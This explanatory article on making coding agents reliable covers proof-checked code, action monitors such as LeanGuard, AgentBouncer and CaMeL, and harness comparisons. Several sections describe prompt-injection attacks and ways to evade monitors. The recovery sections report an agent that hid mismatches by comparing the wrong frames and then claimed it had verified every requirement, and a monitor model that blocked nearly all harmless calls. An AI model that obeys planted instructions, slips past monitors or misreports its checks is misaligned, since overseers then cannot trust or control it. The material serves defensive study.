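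**Theorem.** A program combines the two into a statement to prove: for every 32-bit integer, the function returns the answer that the specification gives.

To prove that the loop returns the right answer, the model has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. Here, neither variable is negative, and `expected(cur, res)` equals the right answer. This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it. When `cur` reaches 0, `expected(0, res)` is just `res`, so `res` must be the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes, with three official checks.

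Lean's kernel checks the proof. The harness also confirms that the model has not changed the theorem or the translated code, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof.

The model controls the search almost completely. It has three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, and can run Lean on its own drafts without limit. This freedom doesn't weaken the final check, but the kernel doesn't check the translation from Rust or the specification. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, every result matched the original. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that a Lean proof of a model-written statement can be valid even when the statement is the wrong one.

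### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The function comes from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, which scores each stage separately. GPT-5.5 did best of the ten models tested. On the first attempt, it wrote correct code for 92% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48%. When given both the specification and the code, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for 14% of the problems. It completed all three stages for 5%.

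Serbanuta and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 prove the same programs correct in Lean. It proved all 1,325 theorems, 71% of them with only one official check, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which built the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

The model in the Lean experiment was newer and had tools, worked examples and repeated feedback, so the rise from 14% to 100% does not measure Lean's advantage over Verus. To make the comparison fairer, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Feedback from the verifier evidently accounted for much of the improvement, although Opus may also have seen the published Verus proofs in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it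 to copy.

Completeness also depends on the generator. On a sample of ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra proved all ten at every level of reasoning effort. Since the check is the same for every model, a designer can try a cheap model first without weakening the guarantee. GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems and Opus proved the rest, at a recorded cost of $643 instead of $1,792. The true cost was somewhat higher because some of Luna's sessions left no record. The median proof took 32 minutes.

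The DafnyBench benchmark removes the hints from Dafny programs and tests whether a model can restore enough of them for the verifier to accept each program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the best single newer model. Together, the newer models solved about 96% of the programs.

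DafnyBench and the Lean experiment both give the model the code and the specification, which makes the task much easier than starting from a request in ordinary language. *P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the model has to write only the proof, the code and the proof, or the specification as well. It also introduces a benchmark, Lean4Commit0, based on real GitHub libraries. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

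Other projects use the same division of work outside ordinary programming. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a model proposes a mathematical certificate that a system has some property, and Lean or an automatic solver must confirm every condition. LLM2Cert may search for new proofs, but it never weakens the statements it has to prove. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), models write a program that produces plans for a whole domain, along with a Lean proof that the program is complete, so a verifier can check the planner as well as individual plans.

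### Checking each token during generation

All these verifiers check a finished artifact, whereas constrained decoding applies a check during generation. Before sampling each token, the software rules out every candidate that cannot lead to an acceptable program and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the model is writing a function that must return a date, and has just written `return text`, where `text` is a string. It assigns a 60% probability to ending the line, 30% to a full stop to begin a method call, and 10% to an unmatched closing bracket. A grammar check rules out the bracket, so the other two probabilities become 67% and 33%. A type check also rules out ending the line, because the function would then return a string, so only the full stop remains.

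`text` has the wrong type, but a method call on it might produce a date, so the type checker can't reject `text` as soon as it appears. It has to work out whether any continuation could still have the right type. If none could, it should have excluded `text` one token earlier.

Mündler, He and colleagues built such a system for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). On two sets of short programming problems, it more than halved compilation errors and increased the number of programs that worked correctly.

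The method needs control over the model's token probabilities. La Malfa and colleagues mention that newer commercial models do not return these, so outside developers often cannot add this kind of type check. The method also guarantees only what the grammar and the types express. The original `parse_date` takes a string and returns a date, so it would pass the type check at every token and still read 3 April as 4 March.

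## The model acts through a monitor that can refuse

A verifier can only check work that already exists, but an agent can do harm before it has finished anything, for example by pushing half a patch to the wrong branch. In this arrangement, the model still chooses every step, but a monitor permits or refuses each action. Some monitors also look for a corrected version. In the ReAct loop, the line that runs the tool becomes:

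```
    decision, reason = monitor(response.request, past_actions)
    if decision is allow:
        result = run_tool(response.request)
    else:
        result = reason
```

The model receives a refusal the same way as any other tool output, so the run continues and the model can try something else.

### Three requirements from operating systems

Operating systems have the same problem, because they run programs that they can't trust with every file. The classical solution is a reference monitor, a component that checks accesses before they happen. It must check every access, resist tampering by the programs it controls, and be small enough to verify.

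*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to coding agents. It quotes Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who wrote that protection mechanisms should be "as simple and small as possible". They reasoned that people using a system normally don't notice an error that opens an unwanted path, because everything still works.

Many monitors for coding agents fail at least one requirement. If a monitor checks the editing tool but not the shell, the agent can change the same file with a shell command. A monitor also fails if its rules are in a project file that the agent can edit. And if a language model decides whether to allow an action, nobody can verify how it will decide in every case.

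### The date parser under a monitor

Suppose the maintainers of the date project write three rules. The agent may not change existing tests. It may not push to the main branch. It may push another branch only if all the tests have passed since its last edit. A run could then go like this:

| The model proposes | The monitor's decision |
|---|---|
| Edit `dates.py` to read the day first | Allow |
| Run all the tests | Allow; the tests for `import_orders.py` fail |
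| Change the failing test to expect the wrong date | Refuse: existing tests are read-only |
| Edit `import_orders.py` to use the supplier's format | Allow |
| Push to `main` | Refuse: protected branch |
| Push to `fix-dates` | Refuse: no passing test run since the last edit |
| Run all the tests | Allow; all pass |
| Push to `fix-dates` | Allow |

The monitor never chooses the model's next action. After the third proposal, the model could have stopped instead of repairing the importer. The monitor checks the patch only through the required test run.

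The two proposals to push to `fix-dates` are identical, but the monitor refuses one and allows the other. It can do this only because it keeps a record of earlier edits and test runs.

### How LeanGuard decides

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present a monitor whose rules are written in Lean, the proof assistant from the previous section. They tested it mainly on customer-service agents, which change orders, bookings and phone accounts through a fixed set of tools.

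LeanGuard treats each tool call the model proposes as untrusted data. An adapter, ordinary code written for each application, reads the current database state and works out the facts the rules need, such as who owns an order. LeanGuard also keeps its own record of past actions. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note saying "the customer has already approved this" has no effect. A real confirmation applies to one exact action, with its arguments and the current database state, and the agent can use it only once.

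**Rules.** There are three kinds. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the action outright. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule failed to evaluate).

The last condition matters when information is missing. Suppose a rule allows a push if the branch is not `main`, and the branch name is absent. A carelessly written program might treat the missing name as different from `main` and allow the push. LeanGuard treats the missing name as an error and refuses the push.

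Rules can refer to the past with three operators. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that it happened at some earlier time, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. The date project's third rule, that no edit has occurred since a full test run passed, would use SINCE.

LeanGuard records an allowed call before the tool runs, not when the tool reports success. If a refund request times out, for example, the agent cannot send it again while the outcome is unknown.

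After refusing a call, LeanGuard can return the names of the failed rules with a hint in plain language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The model itself then has to correct the call.

Lean can also search for a correction without the model. It tries up to 32 changes to the arguments and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the model proposes spending 70 more, the search can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. In the date project, it could replace `main` with `fix-dates`. It could not repair a push that lacks a passing test run, because no change to the arguments would make the tests pass. Sankar and colleagues have so far run this search only on recorded refusals, not during an agent's run.

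### What LeanGuard proves and what it assumes

LeanGuard defines its policies in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. A separate program evaluates the rules during a run. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the definition does. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a proof.

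The agent therefore cannot carry out an action that the policy forbids, if four assumptions hold:

- The adapter reports the state of the application correctly.
- Every action with consequences passes through the monitor.
- The rules express what their authors intended. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and people corrected the drafts. The proofs would not reveal a missing rule.
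- The confirmation records are accurate. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records.

The date project's safety depends heavily on the adapter. If the adapter relied on the model's own message instead of the test runner to determine whether the tests had passed, the agent could push broken code even though every theorem would still be true.

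### LeanGuard's results

On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Vatsa and Eiers also used, Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks. Without a monitor, at least 33 forbidden calls changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, none did, as must happen if the monitor works as designed. The effect on task completion is more informative. The agents solved 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without an explanation, they solved 68.9%, a significant drop.

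The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in the request (direct) or in data that the agent reads (indirect).

| DTap result | No monitor | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks solved | 53.1% | 12.5% |
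| Ordinary telecom tasks solved | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Most of the loss in ordinary tasks occurred because LeanGuard was set up to let the agents read but not write, so they could not book a trip or place a trade even when the user wanted it. Telecom tasks rarely require writing, and there the agents did no worse on ordinary tasks, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The low attack success rates elsewhere are weak evidence of how LeanGuard would perform in a deployment that has to allow legitimate writes.

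LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a misreported bill. A coding agent could similarly misdescribe its patch in a pull request.

Explanations raised the share of refused actions that the models later completed, after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to only 9.1%. The automatic search took about two milliseconds, but only 252 of the 1,613 refusals it examined were due to argument values. It repaired 88 of those, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method.

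These experiments did not include DTap's coding tasks, where LeanGuard would be seriously limited. It refuses general shell commands because it cannot determine what they will do, so an agent such as Mini-SWE-Agent, whose only tool is a shell, could do nothing.

### Checking system calls instead of tool calls

A shell command can start a script that starts another program, and the tool call shows only the original command. But every program has to make a system call to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) places its monitor at these system calls. The monitor can then catch a tool that does its advertised job while secretly deleting a system file, because the deletion needs its own system call.

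The kernel pauses the system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which checks 60 fixed rules that allow common operations, such as running standard system programs, and its earlier decisions in the same run. If neither covers the operation, a language model judges whether it is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The model must refuse unsafe operations even if they seem necessary. The less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the model has to be that it is safe. A change to the user's shell settings may therefore be acceptable when the task is to change those settings, but not when the task is to update a README file.

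If AgentBouncer refuses, the program receives an ordinary permission error and can often continue. An average run needed 28,167 decisions, but only 7.8 of them went to the language model. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent per task. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the fixed rules and remembered decisions, the model calls would take over 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

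They tested it with Mini-SWE-Agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, combined with 340 attacks, and compared it with several earlier defences:

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a safety model | 11.5% | 1.2% |
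| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan that a model can revise | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | The same, with fixed rules only | 0% | 8.2% |

Only 85 tasks had no attack, so each is worth 1.2 points and small differences in the last column mean little. The larger differences show why timing matters. AgentSentinel sometimes recognised an attack and stopped the program only after the damage was done, and 24 attacks still had their full effect.

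The last row shows why Joos and Pradel use a language model despite the classical requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. The fixed rules stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from editing the project. With the model, the agent could work normally, but about one attack in ten succeeded. Most of the successful attacks took actions that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. An attacker can also influence the model's decision through the task description, which is part of the model's prompt. Attacks that placed text there succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others.

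In the date project, each kind of monitor suits a different rule. A system-call rule against writing to the test folder would stop the editing tool, a shell command and a script, while a tool-call rule would have to recognise all three. But a tool-call monitor can read the branch name in a push. If Git connects over SSH, which encrypts the traffic, AgentBouncer sees only the server's address and port, so it cannot distinguish a push to `main` from one to `fix-dates`. A project that needs both rules can use both kinds of monitor, or have the shared server reject pushes to `main`.

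### Tracking where data came from

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program for the task. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an outsider edits the date project's documentation to tell coding agents to send the project's private settings to some address. In a ReAct loop, this instruction enters the prompt, and the model may obey it. In CaMeL, the instruction can become the value of a variable but cannot add a step to the program. If the program already has a step that sends a message, the interpreter's records show that the address came from an untrusted file and the settings from a private one, so the policy can block a message that combines them. This protection does not depend on recognising the instruction as an attack. Hegelich and colleagues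 cite the CaMeL paper's argument that attack detectors cannot guarantee the same protection.

The drawback is that the model no longer chooses each step during the run. Joos and Pradel object that CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, whereas a coding agent has to adapt to results such as test failures. For the date parser, the program would again need a "find callers" branch.

Drift lets a model revise the plan instead of keeping it fixed, and its agents solved most of the ordinary tasks. But when Joos and Pradel tested Drift, it stopped none of the attacks hidden in tools, scripts or the repository's own code. The researchers had to adapt Drift to work with an unrestricted shell, so the result may not reflect how it performs with the small set of tools it was designed for.

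Hegelich and colleagues control data flows as CaMeL does, but for an agent that chooses its own steps. Their monitor attaches two labels to every file and agent session, one for how far to trust the data and one for whether it is secret. The labels travel with the data, so if one agent copies a secret into a notes file and another agent reads the file, the monitor refuses to let the second agent send anything over the network.

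### Why checking one action at a time falls short

Any monitor that checks each action separately can miss a leak through the notes file. Reading a project file, writing notes and sending a report to an approved site may each be acceptable, but together they can leak a secret.

Hegelich and colleagues tested this with 12 attacks and 12 legitimate jobs, each with five steps. They compared three monitors that use no language model. The first was an ideal stateless policy, which ignored earlier events and allowed exactly the tools, programs, folders and websites that the legitimate jobs needed. The second used a single mark. Once the agent had read anything untrusted or secret, it could no longer edit files, run tests or use the network. The third was their own monitor, which used two labels.

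| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Legitimate jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal stateless policy | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Single mark | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Two labels | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Only two of the four missed attacks clearly depend on history. One is the leak through a shared file. In the other, the agent reads an untrusted issue and then runs a command that the issue prompted. The remaining two attacks hide something dangerous in an archive or a disguised file, and a stateless monitor that inspected file contents could have caught them.

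The single mark fails because most coding jobs begin with text from someone else, such as a bug report. Under this rule, an agent that had read the report on `parse_date` could not edit `dates.py` or run the tests.

With two labels, the agent can work on the code after it has summarised the report. The monitor then lowers the report's level of distrust by one step, which permits edits and isolated tests but not arbitrary commands or network access. These remaining restrictions matter because a summary can repeat a planted instruction. They would also block the push to `fix-dates` until an approved clean-up step changed the label again.

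The perfect score for two labels is weak evidence because the same team designed the monitor and the test cases. With only 12 attacks, the result is also statistically compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 74%.

The same paper shows how badly a poorly chosen model can perform as a monitor. Hegelich and colleagues gave 132 harmful and 120 harmless tool calls to Qwen3-4B, a small model, and asked it to answer only "block" or "allow". It blocked every harmful call but also 118 of the harmless ones (98.3%). Their fixed checks blocked 124 harmful calls and no harmless ones. After they added rules for the faults the checks had missed, the checks blocked all 132, but this second score is not an independent test because it comes from the same calls that prompted the new rules.

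Hegelich and colleagues call the small model a worst case, and AgentBouncer supports this. Its larger model, which was also given the task and the reason for the tool call, wrongly refused something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls. Most programs could continue after the refusal, so only 0.25% of the calls failed.

### Required actions that never happen

A monitor can refuse only what the model proposes, so it has nothing to refuse when the model omits an important step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a necessary safety step that the agent has not performed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent added a "remember me" option to a web application's login page. The feature worked and passed its tests, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could remain usable indefinitely.

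They examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests both whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. Among GLM-5.3's runs that passed the functional tests, 56.92% had an unfulfilled obligation that contributed to a security failure, and 30.00% had a forbidden action that contributed to one. Some runs had both. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 45.60% and 33.52%. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the line between the two categories isn't always clear. The login fault, for example, could also be described as the action of writing insecure code.

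Models also often fail to detect omissions. Feng and colleagues built a set of 240 recorded runs, half of them with unfulfilled obligations that engineers had checked. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of these obligations. Three models trained to detect unsafe content or actions each found at most 5.6%. A small model the researchers trained for this task found 57.5%.

They then used these models to advise a coding agent the first time it tried to finish each of 186 tasks:

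| Advice before finishing | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| A general reminder to check security | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Obligations found by Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Obligations found by the specially trained model | 26.9% | 15.1% |

Specific advice more than doubled the number of secure solutions, although about 85% of the tasks still ended without one. The agent could also ignore the advice.

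A monitor can enforce an obligation if its author attaches it to a later action. The date project's third rule blocks the push until the tests have passed. A Stop hook does the same for the end of a run. If the agent copies a customer's order file to a shared folder while investigating the bug, a rule could block the pull request until the copy is gone. But someone has to foresee the obligation and find a way for a program to check it. In the login example, that would mean writing a test that tries to use an expired session.

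## Does taking control flow away from the model make coding agents more reliable?

Verifiers and monitors work whether the model or a program chooses the steps, so they aren't a reason to prefer either. The main argument for a program is that errors compound. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the run, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

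The model still has to do most of those steps when a program takes over control flow. Suppose 20 of the 100 are decisions about what to do next, and the other 80 are work that only the model can do, such as writing patches. If a program makes the 20 decisions perfectly, the chance of success rises only to 0.99^80, or 45%.

A check after every step helps much more. Suppose the check catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry. The model gets a step right on the first try with a probability of 0.99. It makes an error that the check catches, then succeeds on the retry, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.00891. Each step therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.99891, and the probability that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99891^100, or about 90%.

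| Errors per step | What happens to them | Chance that all 100 steps end well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing | 37% |
| 1% | A program makes 20 of the decisions without error | 45% |
| 1% | A check catches 90%, with one retry | 90% |
| 1% | The same, but the model skips one check in ten | 82% |
| 1% | A check catches 90%, but the retry works only half the time | 58% |
| 0.1% | Nothing | 90% |
| 0.1% | A check catches 90%, with one retry | 99% |

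The gain from 37% to 90% comes from detecting errors and recovering from them, which either controller can do. In the ReAct run on the date parser, the model ran all the tests, saw the failure and repaired the importer. A program has the advantage of never skipping the check, which adds eight points in this example. But a designer can get the same advantage by having the harness require the check, as a Stop hook does, while the model chooses everything else.

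As models improve, the same check helps less. At an error rate of 0.1%, it raises the chance of success by nine percentage points instead of 53. However, people tend to give better models longer jobs, and at that error rate a run of 1,000 unchecked steps again has a 37% chance of success.

### How agents recover from errors

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined recovery from failure in ten pairs of recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses, OpenHands and Pi, both of which let the model choose the steps. Across these runs, the model received a sign of failure that it could act on at 192 points, and it responded without prompting from the harness at 180 of them. Its most common response, in 133 cases, was to diagnose the fault or write a targeted patch, and this resolved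 the problem 116 times.

The harness mattered mainly because it determined whether the model received any sign of a failure. In a task from another benchmark, the model Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. It started the image editor GIMP with a script that never closed the program, so the command hung. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so the run waited until its 40-minute deadline. Another harness, openJiuwen, cut off the same kind of command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified what was missing, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. A designer can add a time limit like this without changing whether the model or the code chooses the steps.

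Fixed stopping rules can also do harm. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was resending an edit request that lacked the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had completed a design but written no code when the rule stopped it. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

### Checks that repeat the mistake

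The 90% figure assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in certain tasks, more runs succeed than that calculation predicts. For example, if half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-step runs succeed without any checks. But on the harder tasks, a retry is more likely to fail.

A check can also contain the mistake it is supposed to catch. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to design a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model of the console for comparison. In the openJiuwen harness, Kimi repaired most of the differences, then made the rest disappear from the comparison by matching frame 60 of its model against frame 40 of the design. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement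 again, it spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In another harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

The same thing happened in other runs. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those runs it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. A program could have guaranteed a final check, but the check would have been no better if the model still decided what to compare the work against.

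Giving the review to a separate model call can also do harm. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), one call proposes each step and another can replace it before it takes effect. The benefit grew with the model's ability. When the weakest of four models was used for both calls, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good.

Evidence on whether ordinary tests help is mixed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) studied three models on repository issues. The odds of solving a task were about twice as high when the agent tested its code after the last edit, with the harness, programming language and length of the run held constant. But this may be partly because models are more likely to test their code when they are close to a solution. Rombaut cites an experiment in which prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests changed the success rate by at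 most 2.6 points. A test the model writes may repeat the model's own misunderstanding of the task.

### The COBOL-to-Python experiment

Most comparisons of controllers also change other things. For example, the OSWorld baselines in *LLM-as-Code* used different tools and prompts. Thompson's single-task experiments didn't compare controllers, because a program controlled both conditions. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) set out to vary only the controller.

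Three models translated programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still depend on. The programs came from the NIST COBOL85 suite, which has 382 programs in 13 modules and includes tests with known results. Its programs average about 1,200 lines.

In the first condition, a program applied the model's code, validated it and ran the tests in a fixed order. The program also decided when to retry or stop. In the second, the model made all these decisions. Both conditions used the same prompts, sampling settings and six tools for reading, writing and listing files, fetching web pages, running commands and using Git.

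Output accuracy is the share of tests on which the translated program gives the same output as the original. A run is fully successful only if the translated program runs without errors and passes every test. To measure bad outcomes, Lwin and Kumar repeated each translation and calculated the 5th percentile of accuracy and the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs.

| Model | Who controls | Output accuracy | Fully successful runs | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
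|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Program | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Program | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Program | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

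Program control scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on output accuracy, but model control scored 1.6 to 3.4 points higher on fully successful runs. This can happen if model-controlled runs fail less often but get more outputs wrong when they do. Since a fully successful run gets every output right, the averages imply that the remaining runs got 65% to 70% of outputs right under program control and 43% to 56% under model control.

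Which result matters more depends on what happens to a failed translation. A nearly correct translation is useful if a programmer will repair it, but if the team accepts only translations that pass every test, the number that pass matters more, and that number was higher with model control.

Part of program control's advantage in bad outcomes comes from its slightly higher average. With Claude and GPT, the 5th percentile was 0.6 to 0.8 points below the average under either controller. Grok was the only model with a clear difference between controllers, with a gap of 1.0 point under program control and 1.7 under model control.

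These small drops also suggest that the same programs failed in almost every run. If each program had failed at random in about one run in ten, the 5th percentile would be far lower. Rerunning the failed translations would therefore probably have fixed few of them.

#### Missing run counts and puzzling totals

Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they repeated each translation, and they give no uncertainty intervals for their results. The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance. Each difference has the same direction for all three models, but this is only limited reassurance because all three translated the same programs.

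The original COBOL programs passed 8,886 test cases, while the translations passed 9,006 under program control and 8,986 under model control. The extra passes are not evidence of equivalence, because a faithful translation should also reproduce the original's failures. In the module for debugging features, the original failed 274 cases, while the translations failed only 201 and 208.

The printed totals also don't match the module rows, which add up to 9,084 and 9,029 passes. In several modules, the translations ran more test cases than the original. The paper explains neither discrepancy, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to trust.

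#### The difference in cost

The difference in cost is much larger. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as program control. In the module for reading and writing sequential files, a successful translation cost about $40 under program control and over $140 under model control.

This also makes the success rates harder to compare. The model decided how often to retry, so its runs could do more work, which may explain the extra successes. Lwin and Kumar did not test a program with the same token budget. Their results support using a program for this job mainly because it was cheaper and about as accurate.

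### A model that chooses the next experiment

The best new evidence for model control comes from machine-learning research, where the next step depends heavily on earlier results. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents BRED, a system that improves a machine-learning program through rounds of experiments. After each round, in a single call, the model reads a log of all the rounds and a description of the best solution so far, then chooses whether to start again from the original code, extend the best solution with a new idea, refine it, or stop. It also sets the goal for the next round.

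Wang and colleagues compared BRED with InternAgent, an earlier system that ranks ideas before any experiment and then runs the top three. They ran InternAgent again with the same models and coding agent as BRED. They also tested BRED with less history:

| Task | InternAgent | BRED, no history | BRED, last round only | BRED, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, average error (lower is better) | 0.4245 | 0.4299 | 0.4244 | 0.4172 |
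| Image classification, accuracy | 83.44% | 83.71% | 84.01% | 84.63% |
| Sentiment classification, accuracy | 92.78% | Not tested | Not tested | 95.07% |

BRED did better than InternAgent on all three tasks, but it also ran far more experiments. Its forecasting run tried 24 candidates over eight rounds. The extra experiments alone don't explain the forecasting result, because BRED without history had the same budget and did worse than InternAgent. On image classification, BRED was slightly ahead even without history.

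The tests with less history show that the controller benefits from reading earlier results. They don't show that a model decides better than a program, because a model made the decision in all three versions. Without history, BRED also had to restart from the original code each round, so it could not build on its best solution. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs for these tests, so chance could account for part of the differences.

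BRED also has fixed rules that can overrule the model. In the last 30% of rounds, for example, the model may only refine or stop. In the image-classification run, the model started new directions in rounds 5, 6 and 7, and none beat the best solution. The rule then took effect, and two rounds of refinement raised accuracy from 83.91% to 84.63%, though the model might have chosen to refine without the rule.

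A fairer test would give a simple program the same log and the same experiments. Wang and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which a bandit algorithm (a statistical rule that balances trying options against repeating the ones that work) chose between two options better than a language model did. BRED's choices are harder to reduce to a rule. After three failed rounds of forecasting, the model set a new goal of using connections between the data series, and the next round produced its first improvement. A simple program could have started again at that point, but it could not easily have produced the new goal.

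### From Agentless to Mini-SWE-Agent

The strongest objection to elaborate control programs may be that better models won't need them. In 2024, program-controlled systems led in software repair. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, where the model chooses the steps, and at 38.8% with Agentless, where a program chooses them. The survey warns that retry budgets and other settings differ between such entries, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to program control.

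Other results from that period also made the harness look decisive. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the benchmark's hard tasks in a harness built for it, but only 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness.

Mini-SWE-Agent took the opposite approach in 2025 and left almost every decision to the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while a version of SWE-agent with more tools solved 63.2% with the same model. Barbaste and colleagues put Mini-SWE-Agent's later reported score at about 74%.

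*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard entries that used the same Claude model. OpenHands led Mini-SWE-Agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands' advantage also fell relative to the number of failures. It solved the equivalent of 29% of Mini-SWE-Agent's failures with the older model and 16% with the newer one. For the SWE-agent version with more tools, the share hardly changed, from 22% to 21%.

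### One model in several harnesses

*SemaClaw* (2026) asks whether a harness substitutes for a model's ability or complements it. If it is a substitute, the benefit should shrink as models improve. If it is a complement, strong models should benefit at least as much as weak ones. Several recent studies ran the same model in different harnesses:

- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models on 50 command-line tasks.
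- Dan and colleagues tested three on 642 repository issues.
- *SWE-Serve* (2026) compares Mini-SWE-Agent with the model developers' own harnesses on 53 tasks in software for running language models.
- Hu and colleagues compared Mini-SWE-Agent with larger harnesses on three kinds of work. These were issue repair, ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate a whole program by observing how the original behaves, and GitTaskBench, in which an agent uses existing repositories to carry out varied tasks.

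| Source | Model | Harnesses | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 2 points between best and worst |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | The same three | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mini-SWE-Agent, Pi, OpenCode | 0.9 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | The same three | 1.7 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | The same three | 7.5 points |
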